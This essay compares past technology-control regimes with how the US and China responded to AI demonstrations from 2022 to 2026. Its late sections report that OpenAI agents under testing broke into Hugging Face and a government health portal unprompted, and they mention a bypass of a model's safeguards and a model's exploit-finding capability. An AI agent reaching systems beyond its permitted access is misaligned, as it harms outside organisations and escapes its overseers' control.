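| Zangger Committee | A treaty clause | Slowly | 39 members in 2026, with the list last amended in November 2025 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | India's test | Mostly slowly | Guidelines lasted, but no full meetings from 1977 to 1991 |
| Australia Group | Chemical attacks by Iraq | Slowly | Still meets, with a longer list |
| Supercomputer controls | No single event | Very fast | Limits rose almost a thousandfold, then a new measure replaced them |

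The Zangger Committee is the most informative case. It began without a shock and has lasted for more than fifty years, so a regime evidently doesn't need one to survive. The NSG did begin with a shock, but it stopped meeting within three and a half years. In these cases, the technology being controlled explains the durability of controls better than their origin does. None of the four cases involves controls that began with a shock and covered a fast-changing technology, so they can't show whether a strong enough shock would make up for rapid change. The scandals of 1997 and 1999 didn't keep the computer limits down, which suggests that it might not.

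Nuclear limits can stay fixed because they follow from physics. The National Security Council Under Secretaries' Committee estimated in 1974 that a crude bomb needs between 6 and 16 kilograms of uranium enriched above 90%, and better factories don't change that amount much. In contrast, no particular number of MTOPS separated a weapons laboratory's computers from a weather office's. The first atomic bombs needed hardly any computing by later standards. Export officials were trying to preserve a lead, so they had to keep raising the limit above what ordinary commercial computers could do.

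The nuclear controls also failed for enrichment, where the technology changed most. Early enrichment plants were enormous and used a lot of electricity. Before India's test, the same American plan warned that centrifuges would allow small plants that used little power and were easier to hide. Pakistan built such a plant largely from goods that were not on any agreed list. In both cases buyers found a cheaper route that used common parts, and exporters had to either control ordinary trade or let the parts be sold.

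A competing explanation is political. CoCom was an alliance against an enemy and lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed. The NSG included both sides of the Cold War from its first meeting, because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb, and that interest outlasted the Cold War. This explains well why CoCom closed and the NSG did not. It explains the computer limits less well, because they rose more than a hundredfold after CoCom closed, even though the United States still wanted to restrict military sales to China.

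The supercomputer case makes it less reassuring that AI chips have few manufacturers, a point Belfield emphasises. In the mid-1980s only two countries made supercomputers, and their governments were allies that had agreed on controls. This concentration did not help once buyers could do similar work with ordinary chips. The effectiveness of AI chip controls likewise depends on whether developers can replace the controlled chips with large numbers of uncontrolled ones. That is harder for training a leading AI model than it was for many scientific calculations, because training needs very fast connections between chips, but engineers are working to reduce this need.

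A rising limit would also weaken some AI controls less than it weakened the computer controls. A laboratory designing a nuclear weapon needs a certain amount of computing, and once an uncontrolled machine provides it, the control has failed. Companies competing to build the most capable AI model want more compute than their rivals have. A limit that rises with the market could therefore still keep a rival behind, which is the aim of unilateral denial. A rising limit would be much less useful in a shared agreement to restrict dangerous systems if the compute needed to build one stayed the same or fell.

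## Space weapons, gene editing, reactor accidents and early bans

A supplier regime can restrict a technology without the consent of the countries it targets, but most of the rules on satellites, reactors, germ weapons and the ozone layer needed the consent of the governments they would bind. Some followed a demonstration or an accident, while two weapons bans followed hardly any shock, so comparing the cases is a rough test of whether the kind of shock matters.

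### Anti-satellite tests

On 11 January 2007 China destroyed one of its own disused weather satellites with a missile, at an altitude of 863 kilometres. Asia Times' *US aims to ban anti-satellite missile tests* (2022) puts the debris at about 3,000 pieces, at the time the largest cloud from any single event in orbit. The test hurt nobody, but it showed that China could hit the kind of satellites American forces relied on.

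Two international documents appeared within about a year of China's anti-satellite test, but the test had little influence on either. In December 2007 the UN General Assembly endorsed voluntary guidelines on space debris, which advise against deliberately destroying satellites. Space agencies had already agreed on similar guidelines in 2002. In February 2008 China and Russia proposed a treaty against placing weapons in orbit, based on ideas they had circulated since 2002. It would not have stopped anyone from developing or testing ground-launched missiles like the one China had used. Later that month the United States shot down its own failing spy satellite at a much lower altitude, so most of the debris soon burned up.

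The UN had by then been discussing an arms race in space since the 1980s. In *Takeaways from the UN Open-Ended Working Group on Reducing Space Threats*, Weeden (2023) blames the lack of progress on a disagreement about the main threat. Russia and China said the main threat was weapons in orbit, and wanted a treaty against them. According to Raju (2026), in *Space security governance*, the United States objected that their draft did not properly define such a weapon and had no good means of verification. These weapons are hard to define because a spacecraft with a robotic arm for removing debris could also use the arm to wreck a satellite.

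Diplomats eventually got around this by restricting what states do instead of what they own. The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* says this change led to a new UN working group. Britain had promoted the idea, and a General Assembly committee approved the group at the start of November 2021. Two weeks later, Russia destroyed one of its old satellites about 80 kilometres above the orbit of the International Space Station. The crew, which included Russians, had to take shelter.

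On 18 April 2022, five months after the Russian test, the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. The Secure World Foundation, an American non-profit that studies space security, says the Russian test prompted the pledge "in large part". But SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022) reports that, when the pledge was announced, the foundation also said the pledge confirmed what had been implicit American policy since 2008. Both statements can be true if the test affected the timing of the announcement more than the content of the policy.

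The United States also gave up little by making the pledge. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) notes that the country had shown no intention since the Cold War of fielding a dedicated anti-satellite missile, that it depends heavily on satellites, and that the pledge still allows tests that don't destroy a real satellite. Compliance can be checked without inspectors because many countries can track the debris from a destroyed satellite.

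China's 2007 test had left more debris, at an altitude where it stays in orbit longer, but no American pledge followed. One likely reason is that the Bush administration opposed new legal limits on its activities in space. In 2022, a different administration was about to attend the new working group's first meeting in May and had an obvious proposal to bring. This contrast supports the view that preparation decides the outcome.

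### A resolution without the main rivals

In December 2022 the General Assembly supported the American position by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. China and Russia voted against the resolution and India abstained. These three countries and the United States are the only ones that have destroyed satellites in this way. Sooi (2023), in *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests*, asked representatives and experts from nine states why their states voted as they did and why so few states had made the pledge themselves.

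A Russian expert feared "some kind of cunning plan" to take the capability from Russia while America kept it, and asked how anyone would distinguish an anti-satellite test from a missile defence test. A Chinese expert said that a state fighting for its survival would consider using such missiles whatever it had signed. A South African diplomat gave a more practical reason for not making the pledge, saying that it required technical and legal advice that many developing countries lack, whereas a resolution with three operative paragraphs was easy to support.

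By October 2023, 37 states had made the pledge, and only one more had joined by January 2025. Most of them have no missiles capable of such a test. The United States has accepted the limit, but its rivals have not. On the common scale, the result is closest to domestic rules adopted separately by 38 states.

The wider talks have become harder since then. In 2023 a General Assembly committee approved two competing working groups, one proposed by Britain on responsible behavior and one proposed by Russia on a treaty, according to the United Nations' *Consensus Scuttled in First Committee over Two Competing Draft Resolutions*. States later merged them into a single group that will meet until 2028. Its first session, in April 2025, covered only procedure. Later that year the United States and Israel voted against the annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space. At the group's July 2026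 session, the Secure World Foundation's *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) still recommended a pledge not to deliberately create large amounts of debris, as one of several voluntary measures for states to consider.

On 14 September 2026 the US Air Force secretary became the first American official to acknowledge that the United States had weapons in orbit (Arms Control Association, *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons*, 2026). The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but permits others. Secure World Foundation's *US has on-orbit space control weapons* suggests that these are probably jammers or similar devices, because American policy is to avoid making debris, and adds that China and Russia probably have space-based jammers too. If so, the 2022 pledge is intact, but it does not cover the weapons the three countries now seem to prefer. In October China's disarmament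 ambassador said that voluntary rules could not keep weapons out of space and again called for a treaty (Global Times, *China calls for preventing arms race and weaponization in outer space*).

### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV. Specialists already knew this was possible. Chinese researchers had edited non-viable embryos in 2015, and the organisers of an international summit that December had said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with edited embryos until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. The announcement was partly a demonstration of capability, but it mainly revealed that someone had ignored this advice.

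China responded with domestic rules. Its 2003 guidelines had barred fertility clinics from manipulating embryos' genes but carried no criminal penalty. In December 2019 a court sentenced the scientist to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. A year later China amended its criminal law to punish anyone who implants an edited embryo, with up to seven years in serious cases.

The WHO announced an expert committee within weeks. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries proposed in *Nature* that governments voluntarily commit to a moratorium for a fixed period. The WHO committee did not adopt the idea. Its July 2021 recommendations instead included a public register of research and a way to report suspected abuses. They are not binding, but they may still be of some use. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos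 for a pregnancy, the Russian health ministry called this premature and cited the WHO's position.

Many countries had banned heritable gene editing before the twins were born, so there was less need for a treaty. A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, many of them under rules that predated the twins. A European convention had banned heritable changes to the genome in 1997. A treaty was also less necessary because a government can forbid the procedure at home without waiting for anyone else, whereas a state that gives up a weapon alone may be worse off. However, patients can travel to countries with looser rules, and by 2025 American start-ups were raising money to develop heritable editing.

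### Three reactor accidents

On 28 March 1979, an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted part of a reactor's core but released very little radiation. France and the Netherlands sent observers, and other governments reviewed their own plants. In 1982, the IAEA began sending expert teams to plants, but only when the host country asked. No treaty followed. The newsletter The Option Space, which proposed the five conditions for a useful warning shot, says this was because the accident exposed failures in American regulation but no gap in international law.

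However, no general treaty obliged a country to warn its neighbours of a nuclear accident or set terms for countries to help one another. IAEA experts worked on this gap in the following years. The agency published guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on warning neighbours in 1985, but governments kept both voluntary.

The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 showed what this meant in practice. Moscow said nothing until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish plant had detected radiation. The rest happened very quickly:

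| Date in 1986 | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 May | Leaders of the G7 countries call for a convention on reporting nuclear accidents |
| 14 May | Mikhail Gorbachev proposes an early-warning system in a televised speech |
| 21 May | The IAEA's board asks government experts to draft two conventions |
| 21 July to 15 August | The experts agree on the drafts in Vienna |
| 26 September | A special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopts both |

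The notification convention covers accidents at reactors and other nuclear facilities that release, or are likely to release, radioactive material across a border in amounts that could affect another country's safety. The country where the accident happens must immediately tell the countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA. It must report the time, place and nature of the accident, then supply details such as the likely cause, the weather and radiation monitoring results.

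The **assistance convention** sets out how a country can ask for help. A government that receives a request must quickly decide whether it can help, but it does not have to provide help. The convention also settles questions that might otherwise delay a rescue, such as who directs foreign teams, who pays and what legal protection the teams have.

The conventions left out most of what might have prevented another Chernobyl. They set no safety standards for reactors and gave nobody the right to inspect them. They did not cover compensation, and the Soviet Union did not pay its neighbours any. Each government decides for itself whether an accident is significant enough to report. Reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is optional, although the five recognised nuclear powers said they would. On the common scale, the two conventions are a legally binding communication channel.

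The IAEA's existence explains much of the speed. The experts could start from the guidelines of 1984 and 1985, agency staff had both nuclear and legal expertise, and the Soviet Union was already a member. The Option Space argues that without the agency, governments would probably have needed years. That seems right for a treaty open to every country, though neighbours could have made separate deals sooner. The Nordic countries had signed an emergency assistance agreement with the IAEA in 1963.

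But the agency and the guidelines had existed before the accident, and governments had not been willing to make the guidelines binding. The main changes in 1986 were the accident and a Soviet leader's wish to repair his country's reputation. This makes Chernobyl some of the best evidence for Young's hypothesis that shocks break deadlocks. It helped that the new duty was easy to carry out and to check from outside, since radiation detectors in neighbouring countries would pick up an accident that a government had not reported.

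A treaty on reactor safety itself took much longer. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. It requires members to report on their plants and answer one another's questions, but it sets general principles instead of detailed standards and has no penalties.

After an earthquake and tsunami, three reactors melted down at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011. The accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl. In June the head of the IAEA, Yukiya Amano, proposed that international experts check one in ten of the world's reactors, chosen at random, over three years. In September governments endorsed an action plan that only encouraged them to invite such reviews. Switzerland later tried to amend the Convention on Nuclear Safety so that operators would have to upgrade old reactors where practicable. The United States and Russia opposed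 amending the convention, and in 2015 its members settled for a declaration that is not legally binding.

Fukushima did much less harm abroad than Chernobyl, which may explain the weaker response. The least burdensome rules also already existed by then. The remaining proposals would have admitted foreign experts to plants that governments had not volunteered, or forced owners to pay for upgrades. These two explanations are hard to separate with only three accidents, but the eight years between Chernobyl and the safety convention suggest that a rule's burden matters even when the harm crosses borders.

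### Two bans with little or no shock

In 1968 Britain proposed negotiating a ban on biological weapons separately from chemical ones, because armies were less willing to give up chemical weapons. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. His officials thought the weapons were unreliable and added little to nuclear deterrence. They also had reason to discourage a cheap weapon that could make poorer countries much more dangerous. The Soviet Union dropped its demand for a single treaty covering both kinds of weapon in March 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Its members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the great powers have a veto.

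No germ attack or striking test preceded these decisions. The closest thing to a shock was the death of thousands of sheep in Utah in March 1968, near an army site that had just tested nerve gas. The outcry helped prompt Nixon's review of chemical and biological weapons. But the treaty is a poor match for the accident, because nerve gas is a chemical weapon and the negotiators left chemical weapons for later.

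Later shocks did little to repair the treaty. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the secret Soviet programme. Governments began negotiating an inspection system in 1995, but in July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would probably miss cheats while exposing biodefence work and companies' secrets. That autumn somebody posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. In December the United States nevertheless tried to end the negotiators' mandate. The attacks had drawn attention to the danger, but they had not made inspections any less risky for the countries that would host them.

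The ban on blinding lasers also began with experts. Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject at a Red Cross conference in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross then held meetings of doctors, lawyers and military specialists from 1989 to 1991. In 1995 campaigners publicised American laser programmes, and a Chinese company offered for sale a laser that could damage soldiers' eyes. This was perhaps a small capability demonstration, but no army had blinded soldiers on a large scale. The Pentagon dropped its opposition to a ban that September, and states adopted the protocol in October.

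The protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies can still use lasers to find ranges, guide bombs or dazzle people temporarily, even if some of these may injure eyes by accident. The protocol does not provide for inspections. The United States, Russia and China have joined.

Rivals can therefore accept a shared limit without a major shock. However, both bans covered weapons that several leading militaries thought they could do without. This explanation fits the laser ban better than the biological weapons ban, because the Soviet Union expanded its biological programme soon after signing. A treaty without inspections may be easy to join partly because a government can sign it and still cheat.

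### The dispute over ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects the earth from ultraviolet light. Formal talks on an international convention began in 1982. On 22 March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to cut their use of the main CFCs by half before the end of the century.

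The case for the gradual model rests on the timing of the talks and on the account of Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator. The governments at Vienna had asked the UN Environment Programme to resume talks on a protocol, with 1987 as the target date, before anyone had published news of the hole. In his 1991 book *Ozone Diplomacy*, Benedick wrote that the negotiators set the hole aside because scientists did not yet know what had caused it. Existing models had not predicted it, and it might have had natural causes. Aircraft measurements that strongly implicated CFCs became public about two weeks after the signing. Edward Parson's later history of the ozone regime also gives more weight to an international scientific assessment from the mid-1980s than to the hole.

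Other scholars think this account takes the negotiators too literally. Karen Litfin argued in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the hole made people readier to act before the science was certain, even though officials kept it out of the formal talks. The sociologist Reiner Grundmann also gives the hole a large role. On this reading, the hole could affect what ministers and voters would accept even if delegates did not cite it. Governments could not agree on any limit for CFCs in 1985 but agreed to halve them two years later.

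The Option Space takes a middle position, arguing that the ozone hole worked as a trigger because solutions and institutions were ready, but it overstates how ready they were. The chemical company DuPont supported international limits from 1986, but it was still developing substitutes and did not commit to ending CFC production until March 1988. The newsletter also includes a fund to help developing countries in the proposed treaty, but that fund dates from 1990.

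The ozone hole probably made the Montreal cuts deeper, but governments would probably have agreed on some protocol by the late 1980s without it. The hole's influence is easier to see after 1987, once scientists had linked it to CFCs. In June 1990 governments replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. They could do this quickly because the protocol already provided for regular reviews. This fits both models, since new evidence caused the change and governments made it through an existing procedure.

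### Comparing the cases

Each lag below is the time from the event to the outcome in the same row. The ozone hole was an unexpected scientific finding about a danger governments were already discussing, so it does not fit any of the three usual kinds of shock.

| Case | Type of shock | Lag in years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's anti-satellite test, 2007 | Demonstration | – | No new limit, only debris guidelines that were already in preparation |
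| Russia's anti-satellite test, 2021 | Demonstration | 0.4 | American pledge |
| The same test | Demonstration | 1.1 | Non-binding UN resolution, without China, Russia or India |
| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | Demonstration and breach | 2.1 | Chinese criminal law |
| The same announcement | Demonstration and breach | 2.6 | WHO recommendations |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Accident, almost no harm abroad | 4.8 | First voluntary IAEA guidelines, no treaty |
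| Chernobyl, 1986 | Accident, harm abroad | 0.4 | Two binding conventions on warning and assistance |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Accident, little harm abroad | 0.5 | Non-binding action plan |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Little or none | – | Binding shared limit, no inspections |
| Blinding-laser protocol, 1995 | Little or none | – | Binding shared limit, no inspections |
| Vienna Convention on ozone, 1985 | None | – | Binding framework, no limits on CFCs |
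| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Scientific discovery, influence disputed | 2.3 | Binding shared limit |

None of the three demonstrations produced a binding agreement between rivals. Of the three accidents, only Chernobyl did, so the kind of shock can't be the whole explanation. How much the proposed rule required of governments seems to matter more. They quickly accepted a duty to warn one another but resisted rules that would have opened their plants to outsiders or required expensive repairs. The three binding limits in the table came after little or no shock, or after a discovery whose influence is still disputed.

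These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, and a rule is easier to call undemanding once governments have accepted it. But the cases suggest that a serious AI accident with effects abroad could lead fairly quickly to a duty to report such accidents, especially if experts had already drafted one. A cap on training compute would be a far greater burden on the leading countries, and would be closer to the reactor inspections that governments declined after Fukushima.

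## Government responses to AI demonstrations, 2022 to 2026

AI demonstrations since 2022 have led to domestic rules, a short-lived attempt at unilateral denial, and an agreement between the United States and China to tell each other about serious incidents. Neither country has accepted any binding limit on the systems it builds.

### ChatGPT, Bletchley and Geneva

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Specialists already knew of similar models, but now millions of people, including many politicians, tried one. The firmest responses were domestic. The European Commission had proposed an AI law in April 2021, and legislators added duties for developers of general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit.

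The Bletchley Declaration came eleven months after ChatGPT's release and placed no limits on anyone. American and Chinese delegations both attended later summits in the series, so the summits might count as a weak communication channel between the two countries.

In September 2023, the United States and China set up joint groups on finance and the economy after months of talks to ease trade tensions. The two governments were also preparing a dialogue on arms control and AI, according to sources cited in South China Morning Post's *China and US set up finance and economic discussion channels*. Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold AI talks when they met near San Francisco that November.

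Chinese and American officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI. According to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), diplomats and White House technology officials led the meeting, and each side described how it saw the risks and what it was doing about them. China also complained about American restrictions on its AI industry. The two governments held no second round of talks under Biden.

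At their November 2024 meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that China's official summary made the same point as the White House statement. The statement came out of a months-long US effort to get China to discuss nuclear arms, and no AI event seems to have prompted it. It is not binding and nobody can check it, so it belongs under "no response" on the common scale. That rating slightly understates its significance, because both governments named a specific thing they would not do.

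### DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that came close to the best American systems on many reasoning tests. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for the underlying model cost under $6 million in computing, excluding earlier research and the purchase of chips. A week after the release, the American chip company Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. President Trump called the model a "wake-up call" for American industry.

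R1 was a capability demonstration only in a loose sense. It showed that a Chinese company was closer to the leaders than most Americans had assumed, but governments learned little from it about new dangers. Several, including Italy, Australia and Taiwan, restricted DeepSeek's app over privacy or security. None proposed that the United States and China jointly limit such models. At an international AI summit in Paris two weeks after the fall in Nvidia's shares, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement.

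The timing makes this weaker evidence for the rivalry view than it looks. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI the day DeepSeek released R1, and ordered a plan for American leadership in AI three days later, before the markets reacted. His administration was already committed to racing, and DeepSeek gave it another argument for doing so.

### What Claude Mythos Preview showed

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, saying the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software. The company claimed that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Outsiders could check few of these claims at first, because most of the flaws were still open to attack and Anthropic therefore withheld the details. It gave selected companies and agencies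 access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model independently. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had managed. The institute cautioned that it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, because the simulated network had no active defenders. The test therefore demonstrated a real capability, but less conclusively than the imagined test on a power grid would have. Governments had to trust a private company for much of the remaining evidence.

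Mythos had a large effect in Washington. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, quotes someone from the national security world who told him, "No one cared about AI until Mythos." That is an exaggeration, given the chip controls of 2022 and the Geneva talks, but policy did change abruptly. Until then, the Trump administration had let companies train and release models more or less as they wished.

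| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to selected companies and agencies |
| 2 June | Trump signs an executive order on government testing of advanced models before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars all non-US nationals from Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 |
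| 13 June | Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| 26 June | The government allows selected American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the order |

The executive order of 2 June set up a clearinghouse to coordinate federal screening of selected models for up to 30 days before release, according to Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). Companies take part voluntarily. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that the period was reportedly 90 days before companies lobbied to shorten it. The order counts as weak domestic rules on the common scale. But it fits what Mythos revealed well, and officials who had opposed this kind of oversight issued it within two months. They probably would not have issued it that June without Mythos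 or a similar model from another company.

### The order against foreign users

The order of 12 June is harder to attribute to the model's dangers. Amazon had told senior White House officials that day about a way around Fable's safeguards. An American could exploit such a weakness as easily as a foreigner, but the order applied only to foreigners, including foreign employees of American companies and people who defend computer networks in allied countries. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos early in June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost that access within days.

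Anthropic was also in a dispute with the administration. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", the first time it had done so to an American firm, and the two were in court. On 5 June a presidential directive ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their products. The Stimson Center suspects that officials may use safety measures partly to discipline companies they dislike. Chatham House gives other reasons too, including anxiety about China obtaining such models and confusion about what the models can do.

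When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the order, he said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Rinehart, a critic of the policy, regards this as the start of an improvised licensing system, in which a model is secure "when the government says so". OpenAI was also affected, and limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models that month, reportedly at the government's request.

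For eighteen days, the United States practised unilateral denial against its allies as well as its rivals. Governments at a G7 summit also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. If the scheme led to common conditions for access, it would resemble a supplier regime for AI models, which is roughly what the rivalry view predicts among allies. The US government did not want to give up the capability. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic engineers were helping the National Security Agency, an American intelligence service, to use Mythos against foreign targets.

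### From the May summit to the incident channel

American policy towards China moved in a different direction in May 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Beijing and their governments agreed to open talks on AI. The commitment was vague, and in early July Chatham House still saw only "promising signs of future intergovernmental talks".

Later that month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government health data portal, according to VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster. These were accidents as well as capability demonstrations, since nobody had told the agents to attack outside organisations. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how Washington or Beijing could convince the other that a similar break-in was not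 a deliberate attack.

The first formal talks took place in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry announced them on 24 September in its briefing on tariffs and investment (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi was then on a state visit to Washington. According to China's account of his talks with Trump, he said the two sides could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). On 26 September both governments announced that they would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November, and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes a summit without major breakthroughs.

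The White House called the arrangement the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said both leaders had adopted the term, but China's foreign ministry continued to use "AI".

More importantly, they did not define an incident. An investor who commented to the news agency AFP wondered whether it meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Specialists interviewed by VOA gave different answers:

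- Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.
- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.
- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separated accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks, and wanted anything that touched nuclear command systems to reach both leaders quickly.

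Triolo also pointed out that neither government can share information about incidents it doesn't know about. Each would first need to require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold, and then find technical staff to run the channel. He thought the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that whether it lasted would depend on how it protected sensitive information.

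The nuclear notification convention came five months after Chernobyl and defined what a country had to report and when. The United States and China announced the AI channel faster, about eleven weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, but the announcement gave no such details, and they had no equivalent of the IAEA's earlier guidelines to work from.

Chinese officials apparently intended to fill the gaps in November. On 2 October 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, quoted people close to the Chinese negotiators who said that there had been too little time in September for specifics. It said the next round might cover a common way to grade risks, the kinds of incident each side must report, the deadline for reporting them, and what would happen if one side failed to report. It also said that a "policy window" had opened and that the remaining question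 was how to use it. The situation it described fits Kingdon's concept of a policy window, but given its state links, the account may have been trying to create that impression.

### Shenzhen and the November round

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he hoped to use the AI dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, prevent misunderstandings and keep human judgement in command of the technology. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

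The most specific result concerned military decisions, and the only source for it is Bessent's account. On 20 November he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He first described the scope as "any military decisions" and then as major actions only, which is a much narrower commitment. Armed forces already use AI for tasks such as picking out objects in drone footage, and a rule about major operations might not affect that use.

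The agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) takes from Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It also raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

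Both governments put the narrower Lima statement of 2024 in writing. The Shenzhen understanding would cover far more if it held, but only the American side has described it, and only orally, so it does not show clear progress since 2024.

The promised November round was to be a meeting between officials, separate from Shenzhen. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese financial outlet Caixin, still described the next round as upcoming and suggested that it discuss what developers must do before they release a system. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a news report from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, says that both sides confirmed the 27th as the date and that preparations went through the trade negotiations. It is unclear whether the officials met that day or what they agreed, so the November round can't yet count as an outcome.

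Press accounts do not link the November diplomacy to any new disruption that investigators had attributed to AI. When they mention a shock, it is usually the OpenAI break-ins of the summer. Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks but cited no particular attack. The Shenzhen diplomacy is better understood as a continuation of the September talks than as a response to a recent event.

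### How far the shocks caused the talks

The table puts each outcome on the common scale. The lag is the time between the event in the first column and the outcome, which the event did not necessarily cause.

| Event | Outcome | Lag in years | Place on the common scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Biden's executive order | 0.9 | Domestic rules |
| The same release | Bletchley Declaration | 0.9 | No response, or a weak channel |
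| The same release | Geneva meeting | 1.5 | Communication channel, used once |
| No clear event | Lima statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | – | No response, though both named a restriction |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Restrictions on the app | 0.1 | Domestic rules |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Agreement to open US–China talks | 0.1 | Communication channel |
| The same model | Executive order on testing | 0.2 | Domestic rules |
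| The same model and its successors | Order against foreign users | 0.2 | Unilateral denial, for 18 days |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | 0.2 | Communication channel |
| The same break-in | Oral understanding on military decisions | 0.4 | No response, unless both sides confirm it |

The governments had met in Geneva two years before the July incident, and had already agreed in May to talk again. The May agreement came a few weeks after Mythos, and the administration's new interest in AI risk probably made it easier to reach. But Trump and Xi were using their summits to stabilise the whole relationship, and AI was one of several subjects.

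The incident channel more closely matches what the Hugging Face and Australian break-ins revealed, because it addresses the danger that one country might mistake an accident for an attack. Bessent's wish to exchange testing methods similarly matches Mythos, which had prompted the administration's own order on testing in June. The understanding on military decisions doesn't match the break-ins or Mythos well, because it concerns what commanders delegate to machines, a subject the two governments had begun to discuss in 2024.

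Officials' public statements do little to explain the September agreement. Xinhua announced it without giving a reason, and outside experts, not officials, linked the channel to the OpenAI incidents.

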